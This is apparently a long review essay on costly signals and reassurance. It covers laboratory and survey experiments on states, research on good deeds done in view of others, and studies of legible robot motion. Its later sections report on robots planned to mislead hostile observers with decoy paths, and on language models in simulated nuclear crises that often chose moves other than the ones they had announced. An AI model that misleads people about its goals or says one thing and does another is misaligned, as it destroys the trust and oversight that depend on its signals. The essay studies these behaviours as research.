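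The computer paired players at random and made each of them benign or hostile. The payoffs were ordered as in Kydd's model, and in the second round they ranged from nothing, for a player whose partner betrayed them, to $1. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, each player guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and said how confident they were. The sessions each repeated the game 24 to 43 times with new pairs, producing 8,046 observations in all.

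The signal worked as Kydd's model describes. When the first round was worth only a fifth of the second, hostile players often cooperated to win trust they meant to abuse, and benign players accounted for less than 60% of all cooperation. When the first round was worth twice as much, benign players accounted for nearly 85%. The more a partner had risked by cooperating, the more players' trust in that partner rose. They did not dismiss a deliberate act even though it was meant to impress them, and they gave it more weight when it was harder to fake.

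They still gave it too little weight. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%. With high trust, it reached 54% when the two rounds were worth the same. With low trust, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in 60% to 80% of games even at intermediate stakes, where the signal should have worked best.

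Much of the failure came from benign players who defected in the first round. They did so 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more on average, given how other people were playing. In one such condition, a benign player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in that round and 65 cents by defecting.

These defectors also learned less from what their partners did. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among benign players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes take this as evidence that some people make the worst-case assumptions that offensive realists attribute to all states. Another reading is possible, because the defectors judged their partners after refusing to cooperate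 with them, which gave them a motive to think badly of them. On either reading, the 19-point rise shows that even the more suspicious players discounted the signal but did not ignore it.

Players behaved much the same in late rounds as in early ones, so confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation.

### Hawks and doves

People in these experiments differ widely in ways that the averages don't show. Hawks favour military strength and force, and doves favour negotiation. If the two groups interpret the same act differently, a state can't know how convincing its gesture will be without knowing who is watching.

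*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how the American public responded to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran's acceptance of limits on its nuclear programme ought to have reassured observers who feared it wanted a bomb. But the people who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their minds. The signal therefore pushed Americans' views of Iran further apart when it should have brought them closer together. Kertzer and colleagues explain this as motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that suits their existing outlook and look for faults in information that does not.

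This is a problem for a state that wants peace, because it most needs to persuade the observers who fear it, and their doubts are likely to shape how their government responds.

But a widening gap does not prove motivated scepticism. As with Carter and his advisers, people who weigh an act in the same way can still change their beliefs by different amounts. If the agreement tripled everyone's odds that Iran was peaceful, someone who began at 50% would rise to 75% and someone who began at 10% would rise only to 25%, so the gap would grow from 40 points to 50. With some other starting points, it would shrink. A fair test of motivated scepticism has to compare how much each person's odds changed, or ask people what they think a hostile Iran would have done.

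The evidence from politicians is consistent with the Iran study. Members of the Knesset varied considerably in how credible they found the same signal. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that the members' foreign policy dispositions explained this variation, but their military or political experience did not. The result suggests that how people judge a signal depends more on their general outlook than on skill gained through experience.

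Yoder and Haynes reached a similar conclusion from the students in their game. Only some of the players assumed the worst, though all faced the same incentives. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is supposed to make every government do so. Yoder and Haynes cite experiments by Kertzer and McGraw that found worst-case thinking to be a trait of certain people.

### Whether answers without stakes count

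One objection to these experiments is that respondents lose nothing by being wrong. Someone who spends a minute or two on a paragraph about Country X may not think about what a bluffing state would have done. A minister with the same information would have advisers and rivals, and a strong reason to get the answer right.

The odd results persist when people are paid for good decisions, so carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Receivers in Quek's games ignored sunk costs when their own earnings depended on the choice, and benign players in the reassurance game gave up money by refusing to cooperate. Free threats persuaded about half of the participants both in those paid games and in the later survey, despite the different instructions. But the sums were small, at about $19 for an hour of several games in Quek's laboratory sessions, so these results can't show how people would behave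 if a mistake meant war.

Researchers often answer the objection by pointing to elite samples, and Quek cites the Knesset study as a sign that politicians may process costly signals much as other people do. Elite samples are a good answer to the complaint that the wrong people are responding, but a weaker one to the complaint about stakes, since a member of parliament who fills in a questionnaire also loses nothing by being wrong. Elites also do not always resemble the public. Yoder and Haynes mention a study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which military officers and students differed in how much information they sought, how they handled uncertainty and what they chose.

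The Knesset experiment also concerned resolve, and none of the experiments described here tested politicians' responses to reassurance. The evidence that people undervalue reassurance comes from the American public and from students at one American university. Americans may be unusual in this respect, as citizens of a very powerful country with a long record of rivalry. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more rational than students, the basic logic of reassurance should hold at least as well for them, but the low rates of cooperation may not carry over. Archival records show that Weinberger and the American intelligence agencies discounted Gorbachev's sacrifices when the stakes were extremely high, though Reagan did not. Suspicion of reassuring acts is therefore not just a product of careless survey answers.

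### What the experiments held constant

These experiments vary how much a state gives up by taking an action, whether the action suggests friendly or hostile intentions, and who is judging it. They seldom vary whether the action looks staged. Testing Jervis's distinction between signals and indices requires comparing actions that look staged with actions that don't, while holding constant how much a hostile state would give up by taking them.

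All respondents in Quek's survey first read that other countries' true intentions can be difficult to know, and then that Country X was sending a signal. None read about an act that X had taken for its own reasons and that Country Z happened to discover. In the reassurance game, both players knew that every first move was visible to the partner. The results therefore show that people respond to the cost of an act they know to be deliberate, but not how much more the same act would have persuaded them if it had seemed unplanned.

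Kim's comparison between mobilising and withdrawing does not isolate the effect of staging either. Respondents doubted the withdrawal, perhaps because it seemed more staged than the mobilisation, but the two acts also differ in cost, in how easily a state can reverse them and in how much danger they imply.

In a suitable experiment, every respondent could read that a state had withdrawn two divisions from its border and torn up the railway behind them, and that doing so would set back any planned attack by a year. Half would also read that the government had invited foreign television crews to film the withdrawal, and half that it had tried to keep the withdrawal secret but a satellite had photographed it. A difference between the groups would be hard to explain except as a reaction to whether the government wanted the withdrawal seen. The researchers would still have to check that respondents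 believed the railway had been torn up, because people who suspect a performance may also suspect that the damage is fake.

The nearest evidence is in Kim's dissertation, *Do Costly Signals Matter?* Some respondents learned how a foreign state treated its own ethnic, religious or racial minorities, or how it treated other countries suffering from poverty or conflict. Neither is a costly signal to the observer, yet both had a sizeable effect on how threatening the state seemed, and the treatment of minorities also changed what respondents wanted their own government to do. The treatment of minorities works here as an index in Jervis's sense, because respondents assumed that a state which is cruel at home will be dangerous abroad. Kim also found that people gave democracies the benefit of the doubt while a dispute consisted only of words, but judged them by their actions once either side began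 to use costly signals. People may have treated a state's form of government as informative partly because a state cannot easily change it during a crisis to impress a neighbour. Both findings suggest that observers look for evidence that was not produced for them. But the treatment of minorities and the form of government differ from troop movements in much more than their intended audience, so neither finding shows how much of a withdrawal's weakness as a signal comes from the suspicion that it was staged.

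## Experiments on good deeds done in view of others

Psychologists have come closer to isolating the effect of staging, although they study individuals, not states. They describe the same good deed to two groups of people, tell only one group that others knew about the deed, and ask both groups what sort of person would do it. *Virtue Discounting* (Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2023) reports 14 such experiments, conducted online with 9,360 participants in all.

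In a typical experiment, participants imagined a woman they knew who had bought someone a meal, donated blood and volunteered at an animal shelter. Some read that she did these things publicly, and others that she did them privately, so that nobody else knew. They then rated her generosity from 0 to 100. Other participants read about a woman who, for example, divided food by cutting it and letting the other person choose a piece, and then rated how impartial she was.

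Across all the experiments, the woman scored 82.3 on average when she acted in private and 72.1 when she acted in public. Kraft-Todd and colleagues call this virtue discounting. The 10-point gap exaggerates the effect of the audience because in some experiments the text also gave her motives, usually concern for her reputation in the public version and her values in the private one. When the text didn't mention motives, the gap was 5.6 points.

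Such a gap could mean that people rate good deeds lower when they are done in public, or that they give extra credit for deeds done in private. Two of the experiments therefore added a baseline group that read nothing about who knew about the deed. A publicly generous woman scored about 6 points below the baseline, while a privately generous one differed from it by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. People therefore seem to assume that a generous act is sincere until they learn that it had an audience. The evidence for this is not strong, because the margin of error allows a difference of more than 8 points between the private and baseline groups. In the same two experiments, an audience made no difference to ratings of impartiality.

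Across the series, an audience lowered ratings of generosity by 12.9 points and of impartiality by 7.2. Kraft-Todd and colleagues had expected the larger drop for generosity. People regard fairness as something society requires, so someone who treats others equally in public may only be following the rules, whereas a generous act can also advertise wealth. The experiments did not test these explanations. If they are right and also apply to states, observers should be more skeptical of a government that makes a grand gesture than of one that quietly keeps to a treaty.

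### What an audience suggests about motives

Participants in seven of the experiments also rated why the woman had acted. When she had an audience, they thought she was less principled (less concerned with doing right, helping others or being a generous person) and more concerned with her reputation and with setting an example. Statistically, these inferences together accounted for about 96% of the discount. (The paper's discussion puts the figure at 73%, but the coefficients in its results fit the higher number.) The belief that she was less principled accounted for most of this, while the belief that she wanted to look good accounted for only about an eighth of the discount. But participants may have first decided that she was not very generous and then chosen motives to match.

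The experiments that stated the woman's motives give better evidence of cause. When participants read that she acted on principle, an audience no longer lowered her rating. When they read that she wanted a better reputation, an audience lowered it by 2.6 points. That drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes the full 5.6-point discount. Observers therefore seem to use an audience as a clue to motives, and to rely on it less once they know the motives. A narrator told these participants what the woman wanted, whereas a real person can say she acts on principle whether or not it is true.

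As with a withdrawal staged for a neighbour, participants may have been right to discount the woman's blood donation when others were watching, because an audience gives selfish people a reason to donate too. The experiments kept the deed constant while the reward for faking it varied, so they cannot show whether participants discounted it too much.

### Generosity before and after people knew it would count

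Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, measured how often people fake generosity and how much others discount it. They gave 215 students at Oxford a choice between two ways to divide £8 with another person: keep £7 and give £1, or keep £4.50 and give £3.50. The students then played a trust game. In this game, one player decides whether to hand money to a partner, and the experimenters increase any amount handed over. The partner then decides whether to share the total or keep most of it.

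Some students divided the £8 without knowing that a trust game would follow. Others knew from the start about the game and that they could later show their choice to the player who had to decide whether to trust them. The generous split cost £2.50 either way. But students who had not heard of the trust game could not have chosen that split to impress a future partner, so the partner could treat the choice as an index, although showing it afterwards was still deliberate.

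Generosity was good evidence of trustworthiness. Across the whole experiment, 80% of the generous students chose to share the money in the trust game, compared with 28% of the others. Generosity was probably somewhat weaker evidence when students knew about the trust game in advance. Of the students who did not know, 3% made the generous split and then kept the money, compared with 11% of those who knew. These two percentages together represent only 10 people.

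Gambetta and Przepiorka then looked separately at players who had chosen to keep the money themselves, since these players might be more alert to trickery. The table shows how often they trusted a partner.

| What the wary player knew about the partner | Share who trusted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| The partner was generous before hearing of the trust game | 63% |
| The partner was generous after hearing of the trust game | 40% |
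| The partner claimed to have been generous but could have been lying | 41% |

The wary players discounted generosity that might have been strategic, but it still made them about twice as likely to trust a partner as when they knew nothing. The groups were small, and the gap between 63% and 40% narrowly missed statistical significance. The other players trusted a generous partner about equally often in all three cases. For all players together, the difference between the two kinds of generosity was well within what chance could produce.

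Wary players were probably too willing to believe mere claims. When students were free to lie, 60% of those who had made the stingy split said they had been generous, and most of the liars then kept the money.

### Helping without checking the cost

People also pay attention to how someone decides. A friend who agrees to help before asking how long it will take may seem more reliable than one who asks first. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016) measured cost-checking (whether a person looks up the cost of helping before deciding) and decision time (how long the person spends considering that cost). Someone who skips the check or decides quickly does not seem to be working out what they stand to gain, so observers might treat either as an index of trustworthiness.

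In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment and extended it to punishment, with about 13,000 people in the United Kingdom. Player A read that someone had entrusted 10p to a partner, that the experimenters had tripled it, and that the partner had kept it all. A could spend part of a 10p bonus to help the victim or, in other experiments, to punish the cheat. In the cost-checking experiments, A knew only that the price was between 0p and 10p, but could look it up before deciding. Player B then decided how much of another 10p to entrust to A, who received three times that amount and chose what share to return. The amount B sent measured trust, and the share A returned, trustworthiness.

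Helpers who skipped the check returned 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for helpers who checked, so skipping it was a sound index of how much a helper would return. Observers entrusted 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to those who had, but this difference could be due to chance. Among participants who answered at least seven of the eight comprehension questions correctly, the gap was wider, at 68.3% against 62.7%, and just statistically significant.

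Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked the price or taken longer to decide, but neither difference was reliable. Someone who pauses before harming another person may be worrying about the harm rather than the money. Engeler and Raihani tested this by telling players the price but letting them look up how much harm the punishment would do. Punishers who looked received 48.5% and those who did not received 45.5%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Researchers have since asked language models a related question about punishment in public and in private.

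People can easily skip the check for show. When A knew that B would see whether they checked the price of helping, 69% checked, compared with 78% when B would not see. For punishment, the figures were 54% and 67%. Skipping the check carries some risk, since A might have to pay the full 10p. Engeler and Raihani combined watched and unwatched players when they measured what helpers returned, so their results do not show whether skipping the check became less informative once people knew that others could see it.

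The 2016 result is in some doubt. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated it along with other online experiments. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Only 54% of the studies in the set replicated, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. Engeler and Raihani's larger experiment suggests that people who help without calculating are more trustworthy, but that observers give them little extra credit for it.

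### Displayed and hidden donations

The evidence conflicts most when the actor arranges the display herself. In *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020) asked people to judge a woman who had received a thank-you letter for a donation and had either put it in a drawer or hung it outside her office door. At a Swedish university, 143 participants rated her 1.83 on average if she hid the letter and 1.31 if she displayed it, on a scale from −4 to +4. But 459 Americans recruited online rated her 2.86 if she hid it and 2.90 if she displayed it, on a scale from −2 to +5. When they repeated the test with 398 Swedish participants and the second scale, she scored 2.28 if she hid the letter and 1.95 if she displayed it.

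They suggest the difference is cultural. Swedes traditionally frown on people who take pride in their achievements, whereas Americans may see the letter as encouragement for others to give. However, the American participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Kraft-Todd and colleagues did find a discount among participants they recruited there. The first two studies also differed in their rating scales, and the Swedish participants filled in paper questionnaires on a campus.

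Publicity hurt companies far more. In the last of these studies, a company that kept its donation private scored 2.99 and one that made it public scored 0.81. People may already suspect that companies give to charity to sell more, and publicity seems to confirm that suspicion. Governments may be similar, since observers assume they have interests to serve.

Making the woman's donation five times larger raised her rating by only about 0.2 points in each study, although signalling theory suggests that a bigger sacrifice should be more convincing. Each participant saw only one amount, and may not have known whether it was large. Visible hardship made more difference. Among the Americans, a volunteer doctor who lived in hardship in a poor district scored 4.21, while one who lived in luxury outside work scored 3.35.

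### When a hidden deed comes to light

People seem to know that displaying generosity can backfire. Raihani and Power (2021) review the research in *No good deed goes unpunished* and describe two dangers for a generous person. Observers may suspect a selfish motive, or they may feel that the generosity harms them, for instance by making them look mean. In one experiment they cite, groups voted to expel their most generous members as often as their least generous ones.

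Raihani (2014), in *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting*, looked for hidden generosity among 3,816 donations by individuals on a British fundraising website. The site always showed the amount, but donors could withhold their names, and 4.6% did. Donors were more likely to withhold their names when their gift was among the smallest or the largest for that appeal. They may have feared looking mean for giving little or boastful for giving a lot. The records do not include motives, though, so some donors may simply have wanted privacy.

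A hidden good deed can still improve the actor's reputation if someone discovers it. Raihani and Power discuss models in which actors "bury" their good deeds, and observers who discover a deed also learn that the actor had hidden it. Hiding the deed is then itself a signal, which can be believable because someone who badly needed the credit would not have risked losing it.

Giving secretly is evidence that a donor cares about more than reputation only if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a donor gains 10 points of reputation by announcing a gift, and would gain 30 if people discovered that she had given it secretly. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, secrecy gains her 3 points on average, so a donor who cares only about reputation will announce the gift. If she can get a friend to reveal the secret, she gains 30, so she will give secretly instead. An observer who learns of a hidden good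 deed therefore has to ask how it was discovered, just as the southern analysts had to ask whether the north knew about their codebreaking.

Admitting self-interest sometimes works better than modesty. Raihani and Power cite research in which companies that gave a business reason for their social programmes made a better impression than companies that gave a moral one. A company that admits what it gains is harder to accuse of hypocrisy. Likewise, a state might reassure a neighbour more effectively by explaining how peace serves its own interests than by professing goodwill.

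### How much credit survives

In most of these experiments, a deed that looked staged or calculated kept more than half of its credit. The table measures credit from the neutral point of each rating scale, which is 50 for the good deeds in public and 0 for the letters and the company donation. For the trust games, the baseline is how much players trusted someone who had not helped or whom they knew nothing about.

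| Deed that observers might discount | Compared with | Share of credit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Helping after checking the cost | Helping without checking | 89% |
| Good deeds in public | The same deeds in private | 68% |
| Generosity that might be strategic, judged by wary players | Generosity that could not be | 48% |
| Displayed letter, first Swedish study | Hidden letter | 72% |
| Displayed letter, American study | Hidden letter | 101% |
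| Displayed letter, second Swedish study | Hidden letter | 86% |
| Publicised company donation | Private company donation | 27% |

The 68% for deeds in public includes the experiments that gave the woman a selfish motive, so an audience alone probably removed less. The two lowest figures come from the observers with the most reason to be suspicious, who were wary players and people judging a company.

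Observers have more reason to doubt the motives of a rival government than those of a donor or volunteer. Kraft-Todd and colleagues' participants seem to have assumed good motives by default, and they lost nothing if they misjudged the woman. In the trust games, a mistake cost a few pence or pounds. A defence ministry starts out suspicious, and it can lose a war by misjudging a rival. Survey respondents already doubted reassuring acts by states, and a visible audience may add to such doubts, but experiments on donors and volunteers cannot show by how much.

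The participants were also judging character, where motives matter in themselves. A woman who donates blood only to be admired is less generous than she looks. A government that withdraws its troops only to please foreign investors may be no more virtuous than before, but its neighbour has good reason to feel safer as long as the government needs those investors.

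## Robots that move so that people can read their goals

Robotics researchers can design a movement to reveal its goal more or less plainly, show it to people, and time how long the viewers take to guess the goal. In most of these experiments the robot is trying to help, so they are a good test of whether designed behaviour can inform people, but a weak test of whether it still does when people are suspicious of the robot.

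The idea comes from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which separated two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compared this to the difference between the usual scrawl people use in a diary and the more careful handwriting they use when others have to read it.

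The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together, like the two cups in the earlier example. The direct path is the most predictable, but observers can't tell which goal the robot is heading for until late in the movement.

### Scoring a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa score a movement by the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement with early moments counting most:

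legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the time the movement takes. The weight T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when everyone can see which cup the hand has reached.

The probability comes from a model of the observer, who expects efficient movement and asks which goal the path so far serves best. Suppose that efficiency means a short path and that the observer starts out thinking two cups equally likely. The model then gives

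odds of left cup to right cup = e^((progress towards left − progress towards right) / 5 cm)

Progress is how much closer the hand has moved to a cup since it started. The 5 cm is invented for this example, and a smaller value would describe an observer who draws stronger conclusions from small differences.

In this example, the right-hand cup is 40 cm ahead of the hand and 10 cm to the right, and the left-hand cup is 50 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left. The arm's goal is the left-hand cup, which is farther away. The arm can reach straight for that cup, or swing out as far as 20 cm to the left and then curve in.

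| Time elapsed | Direct path: extra progress towards left cup | Belief in left cup | Wide path: extra progress towards left cup | Belief in left cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 cm | 59% | 9.0 cm | 86% |
| 50% | 5.5 cm | 75% | 16.4 cm | 96% |
| 75% | 14.7 cm | 95% | 23.4 cm | 99% |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments, the direct path scores 0.70 and the wide path 0.92. A quarter of the way through, both paths have brought the hand 12.7 cm closer to the left-hand cup, but the direct path has also brought it 11.0 cm closer to the right-hand cup, compared with 3.7 cm for the wide path. The wide path scores higher because it helps an observer rule out the nearer, right-hand cup, but it lengthens the movement from 51 cm to about 61 cm.

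Dragan and Srinivasa's software starts from the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. These adjustments produce the exaggeration, which the researchers did not program in.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the method on people recruited online, who watched a dot, a robot or a human arm move and stopped the video once they knew the goal. On a scale that combined speed with correctness, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would score about 2.5. The effect was small, partly because people disagree about what efficient movement looks like. When five people were asked how they expected the robot to reach for a bottle, each described a different movement. Like Jervis's indices, a legible path works only if the observer has the right theory of the actor.

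### Passing a robot in a corridor

People who meet a robot in a corridor have to move as well as watch. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide corridor while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used five steering methods in turn. Another 45 people then encountered the robot using three of these methods while they listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone.

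The table shows how long before the closest approach each encounter was settled, meaning that the two were on course to pass with at least 80 cm between their centres.

| What the robot's motion made clear | Time, attentive walkers | Time, distracted walkers | Competence rating by attentive walkers (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | Not tested | 4.62 |
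| A passing side picked at random | 1.22 s | Not tested | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the walker, first method | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 5.66 |
| A passing side adapted to the walker, second method | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 5.75 |

Walkers in a corridor needed to know on which side the robot would pass them. Making its destination clear did not help, since it was obviously heading for the other end. Showing the passing side still helped distracted walkers, although they rated all three methods about the same.

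Whether the walkers were reading the robot's intentions is less certain. When Goyal and colleagues asked them whether they could quickly tell where the robot was trying to go, their answers did not differ significantly between methods. With attentive walkers, the robot also did 18% to 23% of the avoiding when it signalled a side, compared with 14% when it signalled nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from the robot getting out of the way.

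### Words and body language

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues compared movement with more explicit ways of announcing a robot's next action. They showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot at a crossing, turning, passing someone or setting off. After each video, viewers chose from six options what they thought the robot would do next.

| How the robot announced its next action | Correct predictions |
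|---|---|
| No announcement | 14% |
| Body language, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken words | 82% |
| Written words | 88% |

Body language tripled accuracy, but people were slightly less confident than when the robot made no announcement, at about 4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Cohen and colleagues had not optimised these movements for legibility, so a better-designed lean might do better. Online videos may also make written and spoken words seem more effective than they would be in a noisy street, where they are harder to make out.

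People relied on the robot's words more than on its lean, which is the opposite of what we would expect from suspicious observers. A robot can display "turning left" and then turn right without penalty, so its words are cheap talk, whereas a lean is at least part of how its body moves. People relied on the words because they had no reason to think that anyone had built the robot to lie about turning. Differences in how much they trusted the robot to move safely were not statistically significant.

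### Correcting and steering a robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no clear sign that legible motion helps a supervisor catch a robot's mistakes, although motion that reveals the robot's goal early should make them easier to catch. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in holes, and pushed the arm to a different place when they thought it was about to fail. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal, and without correction it would have succeeded either 25% or 75% of the time.

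The robot's record affected how accurately people judged whether to step in, but legibility had no significant effect. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections when the robot was usually wrong and 3% when it was usually right. They also made more unnecessary corrections when the robot was usually right (10%) than when it was usually wrong (2%). Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

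The experiment had only ten people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of legibility. People also tended to wait before touching the arm. With legible and predictable motion, it had on average covered between 84% and 96% of its path by then, so its goal was fairly plain whichever way it had moved.

Legible motion helped much more when people shared control of the arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person steers with a game controller while the robot guesses which of two neighbouring objects they want and assists. Twenty people tried a simulated version that paused halfway. They said that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on its strength. Fifteen people then used a real arm. Legible assistance cut their steering effort by 27%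 but made the task take 12% longer.

Some users of the simulation found the strongest version too assertive. Liu and colleagues also did not test cases where the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that a clear, forceful movement could make the mistake harder to override.

### What the modelled observer leaves out

The legibility formula has no term for how odd a movement looks. The length of the path so far is the same whichever cup the arm is going for, so it cancels out of the odds, and only the remaining distances affect the result. If the hand in the example moved a metre to the left, it would be farther from both cups than when it started. The formula would still give a 99% probability that its goal was the left-hand cup, although a person would more likely think that the arm had broken.

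Dragan and Srinivasa found that their software could exaggerate a movement without limit, so they capped how inefficient a movement could be and tested seven caps on 297 people. Raising the cap made movements clearer up to a middle value, after which they stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a dot's movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to believe that the dot was going to neither of the two possible goals.

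The model does not include the possibility that the arm is reaching for neither cup, or that it is swinging left to make someone believe it is reaching for the left-hand cup. It treats movement as the result of a goal and a preference for efficiency, so its observer never asks why the arm is exaggerating its motion.

A real observer who asked why the arm swung might trust the swing more or less, depending on the answer. If engineers had added it to help observers, it would be a better guide to the goal than the formula implies, because an arm reaching for the other cup would swing the other way. If the arm's owner gained by misleading people, the swing could be worthless as evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer has to estimate how often an arm with the other goal would make the same movement, and can't get that estimate from the geometry of the table.

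### The same calculation used to mislead

A robot arm whose goal is the right-hand cup can follow the first half of the wide path and then turn back. At the halfway point, the modelled observer assigns a 96% probability to the wrong cup. The two kinds of arm have pooled up to that point, because they have moved identically.

According to signalling theory, a good signal should be harder to fake than to send honestly. This one is, since the honest swing adds about 10 cm to the arm's path and the deceptive one about 25 cm. But the extra 15 cm takes only a moment, so it would deter deception only when there was almost nothing to gain from it.

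Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used the observer model from the earlier work to design deceptive movements. Their software lowered the model's probability for the true goal rather than raising it. With two possible goals, this is the same as making the movement legible for the wrong one. In a test with 313 people, exaggerating the movement towards a decoy misled them more than keeping the goal ambiguous or switching between the two goals. The deception also worked with a robot arm reaching for bottles. People who were fooled explained that the movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle, which matches how observers reason in the model.

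A robot may also have both friendly and hostile observers. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, wrote a planning program that describes each observer by a rating from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly) and by the region the observer can see. The program then looks for a path that is legible to friendly observers and unreadable or misleading to hostile ones.

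In one simulated layout, a friendly and a hostile observer watched overlapping areas in front of the goals. A straight path scored 0.44 for legibility to each observer. The program found a path that scored 0.54 for the friendly observer and zero for the hostile one, because it bypassed the hostile observer's area. When the program used a decoy instead, the path scored 0.54 for the friendly observer and 0.29 for the hostile one.

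The program depends on the two observers seeing different parts of the path. In another layout, everything a strongly hostile observer could see was also visible to a mildly friendly one. The program chose a path towards a decoy, and legibility fell for both observers, from about 0.44 to 0.37. A robot can't use one movement to inform a friend and mislead an enemy if both see all of it and reason in the same way.

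Yammanuru and colleagues calculated these scores with the formula and did not test human observers. Even so, the program shows why observers should not trust a movement just because it is clear. A decoy is designed to be as clear as an honest movement, and nothing in the movement reveals to observers that the program has rated them hostile.

### Observers who have been tricked

People regard a robot differently after it deceives them, but they don't always think the deception was deliberate. In a game that Dragan and colleagues ran for the deception study, 12 people tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm could reach it. After two straightforward practice rounds, the arm feinted. Participants then trusted the robot less and rated it a better opponent. Only seven of the 12 thought the feint was deliberate. Three of the others attributed it to the arm's mechanics, for example that it had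 to stretch out before it could turn.

The same researchers also tested repeated deception. In each of six rounds, 51 people watched a dot move towards one of two goals, guessed the goal halfway through the movement, and then saw where the dot ended up. For one group, the dot always exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal. Everyone in that group was fooled in the first round, but far fewer were fooled in the sixth. Once people learn to choose the opposite goal, a dot that always misleads tells them as much as an honest one.

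For another group, the dot misled people in rounds one, two, four and six and clearly showed its true goal in rounds three and five. This mixture fooled people most often overall, because they kept believing whichever goal the movement indicated. Even after two deceptions in a row, they did not dismiss the honest movement in round three. If anything, they were too trusting, because the rule behind the mixture made honesty and deception equally likely after the first round, so the movement carried no information about the goal.

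Of these experiments, the two honest rounds come closest to testing legible behaviour on observers who had reason to be suspicious. They involved about 17 people and a dot on a screen, and a wrong guess had little consequence. The dot never moved directly to its goal in those rounds, so the results can't show whether the exaggeration itself made anyone more doubtful.

In the deception study, Dragan and colleagues asked six people to reach for an object while misleading an observer about which one they wanted. Three exaggerated their movement towards the decoy. Another moved towards it in the ordinary way, because they thought that in a game an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspicious. The corridor and shared-control experiments give no reason to doubt this, because the people in them wanted the robot to succeed and had no cause to wonder why its movements were so clear.

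## Language models as judges of one another's intentions

A language model playing against a rival has good reason to be suspicious, unlike people watching a helpful robot. Researchers can also read what the rival wrote privately before it acted, which historians can rarely do with governments. The experiments date from July 2025 to October 2026. Developers have since replaced many of the models, so the results apply only to the versions named.

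A rational observer gives less weight to an act the easier it is to fake. Most of these experiments did not vary how easy the acts were to fake, so they can't show whether a model took this into account or simply trusted or distrusted its rival.

### Announcements in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Both sides moved at the same time. Before each move, a model rated its rival's credibility, predicted the rival's next move and announced its own. It then chose a move, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the moves.

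| Model | Turns in which it did what it announced | Rivals' ratings: highly credible | Rivals' ratings: not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

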